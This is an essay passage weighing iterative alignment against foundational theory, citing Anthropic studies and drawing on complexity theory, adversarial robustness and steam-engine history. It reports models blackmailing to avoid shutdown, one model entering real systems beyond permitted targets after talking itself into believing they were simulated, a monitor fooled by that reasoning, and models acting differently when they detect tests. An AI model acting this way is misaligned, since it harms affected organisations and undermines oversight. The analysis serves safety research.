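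Kutasov and colleagues investigated why models in the earlier Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. They traced most of the problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas the test gave the model tools and let it act on its own. In this unfamiliar setting, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

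They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured its average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypot tests. These covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Honeypots in which the AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
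| More honeypots with ethical reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row matters most for iteration. In the advice conversations, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, with no tools and no temptation of its own. These conversations are quite unlike the test, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled it. The quality of the advice was essential. Claude drafted each answer, then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how Claude should think and act. When the researchers left out the revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

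The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit for misbehaviour. Training directly on honeypots lowered the honeypot scores but did not reduce misalignment on audits it had not targeted. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to be an example. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

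This is very close to Wentworth's software executive, but in a commercial model made by a company that takes the problem seriously. It shows that his mechanism is real, and it supports his claim that teams tend to train away the visible symptom. But it also shows that researchers can sometimes detect this. They discovered what had happened with tests they had kept separate from the training, and they found an alternative that passed those tests as well.

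Other training carried over too. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. None of these targeted blackmail, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In smaller models, the benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, when one might have expected them to wear off.

These successes may not be typical. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Separate tests also become less independent when researchers use them to choose a training method. Suppose a team tries 20 methods that do nothing about a hidden problem, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the separate test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team can reduce this risk by saving another test until the end, but only for problems it has thought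 of testing.

The jump from giving advice to acting with tools is also small compared with what worries Soares. In every experiment, the model dealt with familiar human wrongs such as blackmail. Nobody tested whether its principles would survive a long period of developing its own new concepts. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods will keep working as models become more capable, and they say that Anthropic's audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude Opus 4.5 would choose to take catastrophic action.

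### Attacks on real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems, probably all run by security companies that check new software, installed the package. One of these systems leaked a password, which the model used to enter a real database.

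When Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that their targets were simulated, and the company took this as a sign of what the models believed. The fuller assessment revised that view.

Researchers showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 each piece of evidence that the model had seen during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, whereas the original model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until it received an unambiguous message that it was on the public internet. A reminder to stay within the permitted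 targets stopped the model in 90% of replays when placed immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when placed three steps earlier.

Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide their actions and no goal beyond the assigned task. This behavior is misaligned, but it isn't the patient scheming that would make iteration hopeless.

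The incidents count against relying on pre-release tests. Anthropic's audits had not warned of misalignment this severe, partly because nobody had tested a model on a cybersecurity task that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. This is the problem Wentworth describes of not knowing what to look for. The earliest incident took place in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

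In a more troubling case, Anthropic trained one version of Claude Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and one version without them. The version without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The tests had given a correct warning, but it was too weak to change the decision.

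One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would also have missed the most serious incident. When it could read the model's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it too accepted the repeated claims that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

Iteration still helped, because the failure came to light before it caused a catastrophe and researchers could then study it. They built simulated tasks whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Anthropic had not been closely tracking biased reasoning when it trained the newer models, so it could not have tuned them to score well on a measure of it. Their improvement is therefore some evidence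 that more general alignment training carried over to this failure. In a direct comparison, a version of Claude Mythos 5 trained with more of the alignment exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against about 4.1 for the released version.

Nobody knows how much of the fall from 82% to about a third would apply outside a simulation. In every harmful run, the model had written, correctly, that the situation was in some way fake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to behave better when it thought it was being tested, while Claude Mythos 5 used the same thought as a reason to go ahead with something harmful. A test that a model recognizes can therefore make the model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

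### From present models to much stronger ones

Many researchers on both sides now agree that the alignment of present models is generally improving. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned by several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Jan Leike, one of Kutasov's co-authors, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests and deceived people in evaluations, and it was not obvious that developers could align such models as they expanded this training.

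Evan Hubinger, also a co-author, is less optimistic about the future. In the comments on Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, one reader said that alignment was on track at the current level of investment and that people outside Anthropic should work on something else. Hubinger agreed that the investment was working and that current models were quite well aligned, but expected the problem to become substantially harder. They disagreed about how far the trend would continue, and more measurements of present models can settle only part of that disagreement.

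Simple extrapolation from past successes assumes that the next attempt will resemble the earlier ones, and Soares claims that at some point it won't. For example, suppose someone starts with no opinion about the success rate and sees ten successes in a row. Under Laplace's rule of succession, they should give the next attempt an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92%, but only if that assumption holds.

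The known cases also had features that might be absent in a much more capable system. Investigators who read the transcripts could tell that the actions were wrong. The models often wrote down their reasoning, and they did not hide what they had done. The damage was small enough that people could try again. Failures would be much harder to find and repair if people could not understand an AI's plans, and a single catastrophe could leave no chance to try again.

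Developers might keep finding and repairing a model's faults by making the model help. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* asks whether they could start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in situations like those in its training, and carefully work towards one that accepts correction in every situation. The first AI would have some tendency to reveal its own faults, which would make the next repair easier. But if it accepted correction only in situations it recognized as familiar, its remaining faults would be where developers were least likely to see them. According to the essay, trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

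Some future observations should make supporters of iteration more pessimistic:

- A serious failure appears in a new model, and researchers who go back to earlier models with the right test find no trace of it.
- Repairs keep passing separate tests and then failing in real use.
- Auditors become worse at finding deliberately planted goals as models become more capable, even with the best interpretability tools.

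Other results should make people who expect a hidden failure more optimistic. The most relevant experiment would study a model that gains much of its ability by learning on its own after developers have finished training it. If its aims stayed the same over many months while it mastered new subjects, that would be direct evidence against the mechanism Soares describes. Tests written by outsiders could also show whether alignment was improving as fast on problems new to the developers as on those they had trained for.

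Both sides would learn more from these results if they made their predictions first. Before training its next model, a developer could publish the rates of misbehaviour it expects on tests it has never used in training. Soares and those who agree with him could say how capable a model would have to be, and how much it would have to learn on its own, before they expected its alignment to fail. If the developer's forecasts stayed accurate well past that point, they should become much less confident that the failure will occur. If they always placed the failure just beyond the newest model, no experiment could count against their prediction, and a funder would have little reason to base its grants on it.

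## How other fields fared when one obstacle blocked every approach

Other fields have met obstacles common to all their approaches, and their histories are some evidence on step 4 of the argument, that effort should move to the obstacle. Complexity theorists proved that whole families of argument could not solve their central problem. Researchers defending image classifiers against deliberately altered pictures found that most of their defences had the same weakness. Steam engineers, by contrast, improved their machines for about a century before anyone had a theory of what limited every engine.

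### Proofs that certain proofs will fail

Complexity theory studies how much computation different problems need. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible group. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no fast method exists, but nobody has proved it.

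Early proofs that some problems are harder than others used a method called diagonalization. A researcher lists every fast program, then defines a problem whose answer differs from the first program's on the first input, from the second program's on the second input, and so on. No program on the list can solve that problem. The argument doesn't depend on how the programs work, so it would still be valid if they could all consult an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers a certain kind of question.

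In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. The second is a secret list with at most one string of each length, and the task is to find out whether it has a string of a given length. A program given the right string can confirm it with one question to the oracle, but a program that has to search for a string of 100 zeros and ones faces about 10³⁰ possibilities. This result is the relativization barrier. An argument that works with every oracle can't prove P ≠ NP, because it would also work with the first oracle, where P and NP are equal.

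The barrier encouraged researchers to study circuits, networks of AND, OR and NOT gates whose inner workings they could analyse. Within about ten years they had proved that several restricted kinds of circuit cannot do certain tasks efficiently. In 1985, for example, Alexander Razborov proved that circuits without NOT gates cannot efficiently detect large groups of mutual friends. But nobody could extend these proofs to unrestricted circuits.

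In the 1990s Razborov and Steven Rudich found a reason. They noticed that the existing proofs identified a property that a good share of all functions had, but that no function with a small circuit of the relevant kind had. A computer could also check for the property fairly quickly from a table of the function's values. Razborov and Rudich called such proofs natural. But cryptographers rely on functions that small circuits can compute and that no efficient test can tell from random ones. A natural proof about unrestricted circuits would supply such a test, since random functions would often have the property and the cryptographers' functions never would. So if the cryptography is secure, no natural proof can show that P ≠ NP.

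The third barrier, which Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson named algebrization, concerns a trick that had got past the first. Researchers can turn a logical formula into a polynomial by writing 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x. They can then evaluate the polynomial at 2 or 17, where the formula has no meaning, and learn something from the result. Around 1990 Fortnow and others used this trick to prove theorems that are false with some oracles. In 2008 Aaronson and Wigderson showed that the trick would not be enough to prove P ≠ NP. They gave programs a polynomial version of each oracle as well as the oracle itself, and the difficulty behind the first barrier returned.

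### The research that the barriers prompted

Some later researchers treated avoiding the three barriers as a requirement for any new method. In 2010 Ryan Williams avoided all of them by showing how to turn a slightly faster search algorithm into a proof that certain circuits cannot solve a particular problem. But the circuits were a restricted kind, and the problem was far harder than those in NP. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni began a longer programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, which applies algebraic geometry and the mathematics of symmetry to P versus NP.

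The barriers also became a subject of study. Researchers in meta-complexity study how hard it is to recognize that a problem is hard. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes their finding that this is closely tied to how hard it is to spot hidden patterns in data that look random. In 2016 Marco Carmosino and three colleagues used Razborov and Rudich's result to prove that a natural proof against a class of circuits yields an algorithm for learning the functions those circuits compute.

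None of this settled P versus NP. Michael Sipser, who worked on it for years in the 1980s, told Quanta that there is still "no road map". The barriers did save people from spending whole careers on methods that could not work, though that benefit is hard to measure.

A barrier theorem is also much stronger evidence than a long run of failures. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, asks whether ten years of failure by AI on a problem would show that known techniques are insufficient. He thinks it probably would not, since AI might still have missed some connection between known ideas. A 2021 result on algebraic circuits illustrates this. Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas needed no new tools to prove that some problems are hard for a restricted kind of algebraic circuit, according to Quanta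 Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022). They had noticed what Srinivasan called "a very silly way" around a decades-old roadblock.

### How AI proved VP ≠ VNP

Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic version of P versus NP in 1979, hoping it would be easier. It compares two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger tables have many more terms, over six billion for a 13 × 13 table, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. There are shortcuts for the determinant, but nobody had found one for the permanent. Valiant conjectured that none exists, which is written VP ≠ VNP.

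On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that Valiant was right, written by AI. Anthropic's shows that computing the permanent of an n × n table by addition and multiplication takes at least about

2^((log n)^(4/3)) = n^((log n)^(1/3))

steps, leaving out a constant in the exponent. With logarithms to base 2, this is n² when n is 256 and n³ when n is about 134 million. The power keeps rising, so no fixed power of n is ever enough. The result still leaves a huge gap. At n = 256 the formula gives 65,536 steps, while the best known method takes roughly 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.

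This problem was the first target of Geometric Complexity Theory, but neither company's proof uses that theory. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof contains "essentially no algebraic geometry". The proof divides the problem into two cases using a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, a theory Volker Strassen developed in the 1980s to study matrix multiplication. A fairly standard algebraic argument handles one case, and diagonalization handles the other. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book" and finds OpenAI's proof similar, with a difficult compression step followed by diagonalization.

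So the proofs did not come from the main programme that researchers had built in response to the barriers. They end with the very method whose limits Baker, Gill and Solovay had exposed. There is no contradiction in this, because the 1975 result rules out only arguments that work with every oracle, and a longer proof can contain diagonalization as one step. Williams's proof had done so too. Aaronson expects that diagonalization is also what lets the new proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier, but could not yet explain how they get past an algebraic version of relativization. (The first reader to comment asked whether such a barrier even exists.)

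For alignment funders, this evidence favours theory, since Strassen's work was as abstract as anything in agent foundations and turned out to be essential. But Strassen was working on a different problem, so his work is poor evidence for theory aimed directly at the obstacle. The barriers may have influenced the proofs in ways that don't show, because the AI models were presumably trained on papers that discuss the barriers.

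It is also unclear how much closer a proof of P ≠ NP now is. Fortnow says algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones. A program can test whether an algebraic circuit computes anything except zero by trying random numbers, but the matching question for even very simple logic circuits is NP-complete, meaning as hard as anything in NP. Fortnow sees no good approach to P versus NP and compares using language models on it to sending cavemen to the Moon. Aaronson is less sure. The day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, OpenAI proved that the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as about n^2.25 and no more slowly. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson admits he never expected such a limit to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. The Czech site Root.cz, in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, reports that Aaronson now feels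 for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off.

Two leading experts who know the barriers equally well disagree about whether the problem is nearly solved or out of reach for a lifetime. Estimates of q, the chance that somebody solves alignment's shared problem in time, deserve at least as much doubt as their predictions.

### Defences that hid their errors

The second precedent is closer to alignment because it concerns neural networks that people tried to make safe. In the early 2010s researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Many teams proposed defences. They usually tested a defence by using the network's gradient, which measures how each small change to the picture would affect the answer, to search for changes that caused a mistake.

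Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a major conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making the gradient uninformative, so the usual tests found few of the mistakes that were still there. With better tests, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Wentworth fears that RLHF follows the same pattern, making errors harder to find without removing them. But the objection applied to only seven of the nine defences. One of the other two was adversarial training, which trains the network on altered pictures. On a standard set of small images, the network still gave the right answer about 47% of the time under attack. Researchers kept improving the method with larger networks and more data, and by 2024 the best result on a tougher test was about 74%. Anyone who had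 assumed the objection applied to every defence would have abandoned adversarial training before these improvements.

Other researchers wanted a guarantee that no test could overturn. Some had begun before 2018, and Athalye and colleagues had left such certified defences out of their survey, so the exposure of the seven was only part of the reason for the turn. The most widely used method is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of a picture, classify every copy and take a vote. A small change to the original picture only slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote very much. If the winning label has a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, no change smaller than

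R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it. With σ = 0.5, a label that wins 90% of the votes is safe up to a distance of 0.64, and one that wins 99% is safe up to 1.16. (The probability comes from a sample, so there is a small chance, 0.1% in their experiments, that a certificate is wrong.)

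The guarantee covers every change within that distance, including ones nobody has thought of. In this respect it resembles what Wentworth wants from a True Name. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct answer for 49% of pictures against any change smaller than 0.5. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by cleaning up the noisy copies with an image generator, which other people had built for another purpose as part of ordinary progress in AI.

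A distance of 0.5 only allows someone to change one colour value in one pixel by half its range, or all 150,528 values in a typical picture by about a third of one brightness step. It doesn't cover a rotated picture or a sticker on a road sign. The guarantees available for language models in 2025 were similarly narrow, such as protection against a limited number of added words. Researchers had also repeated the older mistake. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. Developers had reported that attacks almost never worked against most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

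Certification thus provided the guarantees it was meant to provide, within limits that its users could state. It didn't lead to a classifier that sees as people do, and most developers of large AI systems still depend on methods with no guarantee.

### A century of engines without a theory

Wentworth claims in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that engineering typically works well where people already have a mostly solid theory. He thinks pure trial and error usually doesn't work very well without a theory to narrow the search. Steam power is the best-known reason to doubt this.

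Thomas Newcomen built the first successful piston engine in 1712, to pump water out of a mine. It wasted nearly all the heat from its coal. James Watt noticed one cause in the 1760s. The cold water sprayed in to condense the steam at the end of each stroke also chilled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to reheat it. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel. Others later raised the pressure, and from 1811 engineers at the mines of Cornwall published monthly figures for how much water each engine lifted per bushel of coal. By the early 1820s the best engines did more than ten times as much work as Newcomen's had with the same amount of coal.

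Nobody yet knew what limited them all. In 1824 Sadi Carnot showed that the most work an engine can get from heat depends only on the temperatures between which it operates, whether it uses steam, air or anything else. In modern terms, the largest share of the heat that can become work is

1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C can never turn more than 26% of its heat into work. Carnot reached this conclusion while still thinking of heat as an indestructible fluid, and engineers paid little attention for decades.

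Wentworth could answer that the early engineers did have some theory. Newcomen's engine depended on seventeenth-century discoveries about air pressure, and Watt measured the heat in steam and discussed it with the chemist Joseph Black. This answer makes Wentworth's claim more plausible but also weaker. If knowing about air pressure counts as a solid foundation for steam engines, the current understanding of how neural networks learn might count as one for AI.

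The causation could also run the other way. People may have good theories of the things they build well because working machines gave them something to study. Carnot's theory was about engines that already existed, and without them he would have had little reason to develop it.

The theory did become useful later. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's limit and tried to design an engine that came much closer to it. His original plan failed, and he needed about four years of trials and a change of design to get a good engine. It turned about 26% of its fuel's heat into work, far more than the steam engines of the day. Diesel started with theory and then spent years fixing the design, which is close to what Wentworth recommends, though Newcomen and Watt show that it isn't the only route.

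### When turning to the obstacle paid

In both fields that turned to a shared obstacle, researchers first stated the obstacle precisely. Baker, Gill and Solovay defined the arguments they were ruling out, so Williams knew what a new argument would need. Athalye and colleagues identified the step at which each of seven defences went wrong. Alignment researchers have come closest to this precision with the honest and dishonest reporters in ELK. The sharp left turn is much vaguer, so on this evidence the case for moving effort to it is weaker than the case for moving effort to ELK.

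The fields also had ways to tell whether work was making progress. A computer can check a proof, Cornish engineers had their monthly figures, and anyone could compare certified accuracy at a given distance. The seven broken defences had scores too, but those measured how well the developers' own tests worked. In alignment, the closest thing to a fair measure is an audit for planted goals, which covers only goals that people know how to plant. A certificate like Cohen's would require a definition of how far a new situation is from the ones in training, and nobody has one that would cover an AI developing new concepts.

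The third condition was that failures were tolerable in the meantime. A wrong proof wastes a month of a reviewer's time, and a fooled classifier in a laboratory harms nobody. Steam was far more dangerous. In 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamboat, exploded and killed more than a thousand people, but other people were still alive to write safety rules. This condition mostly holds for present AI models, but it would not hold for a system whose first serious failure was a catastrophe. Having a theory beforehand would then matter more, but researchers would lack the kind of mistakes that Watt, Carnot and Diesel all learned from.

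Three hand-picked cases can't establish much, because one debatable judgement about one field can change which view they support. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that theory aimed at a shared obstacle is the main source of progress in 60% of such fields or in only 30%. Certified robustness counts for theory, at least where people need a guarantee, and early steam power counts against it. If complexity theory also counts for it, the probability of the 60% view rises from 50% to 70%. But if the route to VP ≠ VNP means that complexity theory counts against it, that probability falls to 40%.

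Even this calculation treats the cases as a random sample, but they are famous ones. Baker, Gill and Solovay's barrier is well known because it is a theorem. A list of precedents is much less likely to include a field that spent decades on an obstacle that turned out not to matter, or one whose engineers tried every approach they could without a theory and failed.

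## Can the foundational work be finished in time?

In the worked model, q is the chance that somebody solves the shared problem in time. Even a good solution adds nothing to q if it arrives after developers have built a dangerous system. Foundational work therefore deserves priority only if it can finish, or at least become useful, before developers need it.

### How long the work might take

Soares estimated in 2022 that, at the previous decade's pace, researchers doing the kind of work MIRI supported would take a century to understand minds well enough to align them. He added that early breakthroughs might lead to others and shorten the wait. The figure is one expert's judgement, and he didn't show a calculation behind it.

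If five people would need a century to finish this work, it would take 500 person-years. Fifty people could then finish in ten years, and 500 people in one, if they could divide the work perfectly.

Soares doubts that the foundational work can be finished in time. He distinguishes parallel research, which goes faster with more people, from serial research, in which each step has to wait for the one before. Observing how current models behave is mostly parallel, but developing a theory of minds is mostly serial, because researchers need the right concepts before they can see what to ask next. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without spending years rebuilding the relevant concepts. He also thinks fields often advance when a new generation is trained in a slightly wrong theory and learns it well enough to replace it. If alignment requires three such generations, five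 years will probably be too short, however many researchers work on it.

Let S be the years of serial work, W the working years of parallel work, and n the number of researchers. If the two kinds of work follow one another, the total time is

S + W/n

Suppose 20 of Soares's 100 years are serial. The other 80 years, with five researchers, amount to 400 working years of parallel work. Fifty people would then need 28 years and 500 people almost 21. The work would take at least 20 years however many people joined, which is the same kind of limit that Amdahl's law describes.

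Soares uses a similar example against researchers who justify advancing AI capabilities by the benefits for alignment. In his example, alignment needs 25 years of serial work and dangerous AI is 26 years away. A project that completed 900 working years of parallel research but brought the AI forward by two years would be fatal, because only 24 years would remain.

This distinction complicates Soares's other argument, that the problem is badly neglected and that fifty people would have a much better chance than five. New recruits can't speed up serial work that somebody else has begun, but they can start their own lines of work, one of which might be much shorter. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding in the time available, the chance of at least one succeeding is about 10% with five attempts and 64% with fifty. A funder who accepts both of Soares's arguments should therefore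 pay recruits to pursue different ideas rather than join the largest existing programme.

### How much time there may be

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

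Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks on the investigation. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

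Outsiders can't fully check this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The AI Futures Project has also moved its forecasts both earlier and later. In December 2025 its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The METR assessment suggests this revision was a mistake, but the revision also shows how far a forecast can move when one assumption changes.

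In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had slowed down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than this, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 with no fallback.

For a funder, the spread of possible dates matters more than the most likely one. Suppose extra foundational work would raise q from 0.05 to 0.10 if 20 years remained, but achieve nothing if developers needed the answer within five. A funder who gives the longer period a 25% chance should expect the work to raise q by only 0.0125. With scheme B from the worked model, this gains about 0.006, barely more than the 0.005 from choosing scheme A instead. On these numbers, the chance of a short timeline removes most of the advantage of foundational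 work, but the work still has some value.

The forecasts also affect every other slow project. They imply a possible source of help as well as a deadline, because a superhuman AI researcher might do the missing alignment research itself.

### Doing the work now

John Wentworth expects people to need much of the understanding before they can outsource alignment research to an AI. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he compares the developers to a client in a comic video who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

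A client who knows little about a subject may misunderstand a good expert's answer, or may hire a bad expert, because it takes some knowledge to recognize a good one. Developers who try to reward an AI for good alignment research have the same problem, since they can reward only what looks good to them. If they don't notice that an answer is wrong, they won't know to fix it, so trial and error can't help.

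In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it just proposed. The model produces text that would plausibly follow such a question on the internet. A colleague with interpretability tools correctly reports that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, and their boss decides to trust the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this. A better interface could prevent some of them, but its designer would have to know which mistakes to expect.

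A calculation with invented numbers shows why the client's judgement could matter so much. Suppose one in ten of an AI's research proposals is sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and half of the flawed ones. Only about 17% of the accepted proposals are sound. If the reviewers learn enough to accept only 10% of the flawed ones, that share rises to 50%, and if they accept only 1%, it rises to 91%. A better AI would also help. If half its proposals were sound, 64% of the proposals accepted by the original reviewers would be sound.

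One reviewer of the essay objects that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were mostly false, someone who solved alignment could never convince others of the solution. The reviewer thinks cautious developers could get some value from an AI's proposals by taking one step at a time and reflecting on each at length, but reckless developers might get reckless plans from their AI. The reviewer also sees no reliable way to tell whether an AI trained to explain itself well on familiar subjects would do so on alignment, where the developers can't judge its explanations.

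On Wentworth's argument, foundational work depends less on being finished early, because it can help before it is complete. Soares's estimate of a century was for a full understanding, but a client who understands part of the problem can already ask better questions and reject more bad answers. The 2025 version of *The Plan* accepts that researchers will need to delegate some work to AI if time is short. Wentworth still expects human understanding to be the main limit, because people will have to distinguish real progress from "slop". He therefore plans to keep working on foundational questions until very late.

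Someone who agrees should spend the next year getting better at judging an AI's advice on alignment. That means studying how to align systems much smarter than people, rather than techniques that work only on present models. Wentworth recommends studying the difficult parts, because that is where researchers will most need to judge the advice. By this standard, a researcher who learns why twenty attractive definitions of "goal" fail has done something useful, even without finding one that works.

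### Having AI do the work

AI companies are already automating a great deal of their research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a regular measure of this automation. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large pieces under close direction, but it was not fully autonomous in any area.

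These figures cover all of Anthropic's AI research, most of which isn't about safety. In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research, and about 12% of the part that AI systems used to do research themselves. Anthropic warns that computing power is an imperfect measure, since safety research can take a lot of time without much computing. METR's assessment likewise measured how fast models were becoming more capable. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, on METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

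OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its goal of building an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a way to start automating alignment research before people can judge everything an AI produces. Developers would first automate the research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then use the results to help automate conceptual research, which is harder to evaluate. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he takes some comfort that other fields also have trouble evaluating an AI's work, which can slow the automation of capability research and which companies have strong commercial reasons to solve. But mistakes in those fields may matter less, and the solutions may come too late for alignment.

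A commenter on the essay doubts that the two stages can be separated. Experimenters often fail to measure what they think they are measuring, and discovering this takes conceptual work. For example, it was routine to run the honeypots in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored perfectly, but somebody had to ask whether they measured the model's behaviour or its ability to recognize a test.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects undetected errors to be a bigger problem in automated alignment research than in human research. Training against human reviewers leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. AI systems also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and may propose solutions that depend on arguments people can't evaluate. Copies of one model are also likely to share errors, so a thousand agents that agree may provide little more evidence than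 one.

Human attention is already scarce. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any time in August, according to Raj. Its monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people saw about 50 of the most serious. That may be enough to catch forbidden actions, but researchers would need to read an argument about alignment far more closely to judge whether it was sound.

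### Proofs and definitions

The recent proofs of long-open conjectures are the best evidence that AI can do difficult theoretical work quickly. But when AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, they were answering a precise question that Valiant had posed decades earlier. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions describe what people care about.

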